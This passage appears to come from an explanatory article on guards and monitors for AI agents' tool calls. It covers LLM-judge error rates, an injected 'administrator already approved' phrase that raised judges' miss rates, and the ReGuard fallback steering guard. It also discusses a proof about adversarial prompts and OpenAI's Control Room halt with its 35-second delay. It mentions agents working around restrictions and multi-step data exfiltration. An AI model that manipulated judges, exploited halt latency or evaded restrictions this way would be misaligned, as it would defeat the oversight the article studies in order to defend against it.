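|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | About 994,900 |

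Fewer than 2% of the blocked calls are unsafe. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take a person more than 42 hours. A reviewer who sees about 53 false alarms for every real one may start to approve calls without reading them. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 50 times lower, at about 0.01%, for half of the alarms to be real.

A fixed rule can reduce the problem by selecting which calls the judge checks. If it selects 10,000 calls that include all 100 unsafe ones, the same judge still catches 95 but raises only about 50 false alarms. However, the judge can't catch any unsafe call that the rule doesn't select.

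Tuning the judge better helps only up to a point. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result that gives the lowest possible false-alarm rate for each miss rate. No combination of judges can achieve a lower rate with the same information.

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attacks. For each judge, a statistical method chose a threshold meant to keep the miss rate below a target. With a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because there were too few attacks to certify a rate that low. Each threshold was based on about 17 attacks, and the method always allows for one further miss, so the lowest rate it could certify was 1/(17 + 1) ≈ 5.6%. With a target of 10%, one of the stronger judges missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary instructions.

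Attackers can also influence a judge through the text it reads. Ray added a short phrase to the attacks to say that an administrator had already approved the action. For eight of 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Such an increase can destroy a statistical guarantee. To keep the chance of any unsafe call getting through a task below δ, engineers can limit the miss rate to δ/H, where H is the number of calls. For 20 calls and a 5% risk, that is 0.25% per call. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η, the guaranteed limit becomes:

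δ + Hη = 0.05 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.05

A probability can't exceed 1, so with η at 20 percentage points the limit guarantees nothing.

Blocking also changes what an agent does next. After a refusal, it may give up or try another unsafe action. Records of unguarded runs cannot show which will happen, so Ray ran an agent 949 times with guards and 949 times without them.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
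|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24% |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18% |

The drop from 45 to 30 was not statistically significant. The smaller model stopped most attacks, but it did so by blocking most calls. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without this guard, and five succeeded only with it.

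### Steering to a safe action

A guard that only refuses relies on inaction being safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, present ReGuard, a guard that replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, as safety filters on aircraft do. It uses a margin ℓ that measures the distance to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. From this it estimates:

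V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

Here z is the agent's text-based picture of the situation, and a policy is a way of choosing actions. V is the smallest margin the agent would reach if it did its best to stay safe from now on. The safe set contains the situations in which V is zero or positive. Q is the same quantity for an agent that first takes a particular action. If Q is positive, the action goes through. Otherwise, the fallback chooses actions with a high Q.

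Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with two items at $20 and eight at $5, which total $80. It can remove only two items before checkout. Removing both $20 items brings the total to $40. If it removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55. A guard that looks only at the next step would accept that removal because it brings the total closer to the budget. ReGuard should reject it because the agent could no longer get within the budget.

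An aircraft's filter can calculate its margin from equations of motion. A shopping website has no such equations, so Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate V and Q. Because these estimates are approximate, the guard has no proof of safety.

In the driving test, a model read a text description of the road and steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles. The table shows the results when each system did all the steering.

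| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 68% |
| Guard with access to exact positions | 85% | 13% |

The general models are now old, so newer ones may do better. ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own steering could not recover.

The researchers then had ReGuard supervise three other language models and intervene only when it predicted danger. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any other guard tested. A version of LlamaGuard that can only refuse had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused, whereas a real car would keep moving. Adding a fallback to LlamaGuard hardly helped, because it had learned to detect only actions that cause a crash in the next step, when it was often too late to steer away.

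In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. The small model the researchers built ReGuard from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence of an improvement.

The method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome is safe, and many software tasks lack one. ReGuard also works only for the definition of failure it was trained on. For some actions, engineers can write a fallback by hand. For example, AgentSpec's predefined actions could move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it.

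### Vassilev's proof about adversarial prompts

Many guards try to recognise malicious prompts before the agent acts on them. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, presents a proof that no finite set of such guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards institute. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

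1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer one.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
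3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for one of them. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This search program is short, because only the number n in it grows. Writing n = 1,000,000 takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
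5. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and gives a second version of the theorem for prompts of limited length. But the statement that the checker cannot verify is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it, and a filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful ones through. The conclusion therefore needs a further argument showing that unprovable facts about prompts imply that a harmful prompt will get through.

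Vassilev's practical argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous, and attackers can hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters. NIST recommends that operators continuously monitor and update their guardrails. Updates can help because a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones, and the proof does not provide a way to find a prompt that works.

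### Guarantees for a small set of actions

A guard on actions does not have to interpret the prompt, so it can still block unsafe actions even if no filter can recognise every malicious prompt. Suppose an agent has three tools, each of which reads, writes or deletes a single file, and the guard allows only paths inside the project. Even if a malicious prompt takes full control of the model, the model can only propose calls to these tools, and the guard checks every path in the same way regardless of the prompt. Ray's soundness condition covers every sequence of proposals, including one chosen by an attacker.

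This guarantee requires complete mediation, a correct path check and a gate that the agent cannot alter. It is also narrow, because the attacker could still make the agent delete the whole project or write false figures into a report.

It is much harder to guarantee that a guard will block unsafe actions when the agent can call a Python interpreter, because one call can contain any program, and no check can predict what every program will do. Engineers can run the interpreter in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the operating system blocks access to files outside the project. The guard then checks each file operation as it happens instead of predicting it from the program's text.

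### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI combines isolation with monitoring and a central way to stop jobs. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Agents have sometimes worked around restrictions, so OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

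OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system, which halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model under training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or order a halt.
2. For a halt, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
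3. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, it refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software temporarily stores permissions. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. Auto GCAS does the opposite and disables itself when it detects unreliable sensor data. Both choices make sense because an unnecessary halt usually only delays a research job, while an unnecessary pull-up could endanger a pilot.

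If a job runs 1,000 agents and each makes a call every five seconds, they could make up to 7,000 calls in the 35 seconds after the order to halt. A central halt can therefore limit how far a problem spreads, but a check on each call is still necessary to prevent the first irreversible action.

Checks on single tool calls can miss danger that builds up over several steps. An agent might read a confidential file, copy parts of it into a report and send the report to an outside address, with each step looking acceptable by itself. OpenAI describes a move from judging single actions to judging whole trajectories, the sequences of actions an agent takes during a task.

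In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The long-term aim is an assurance case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that such a case is harder to make for AI models, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.
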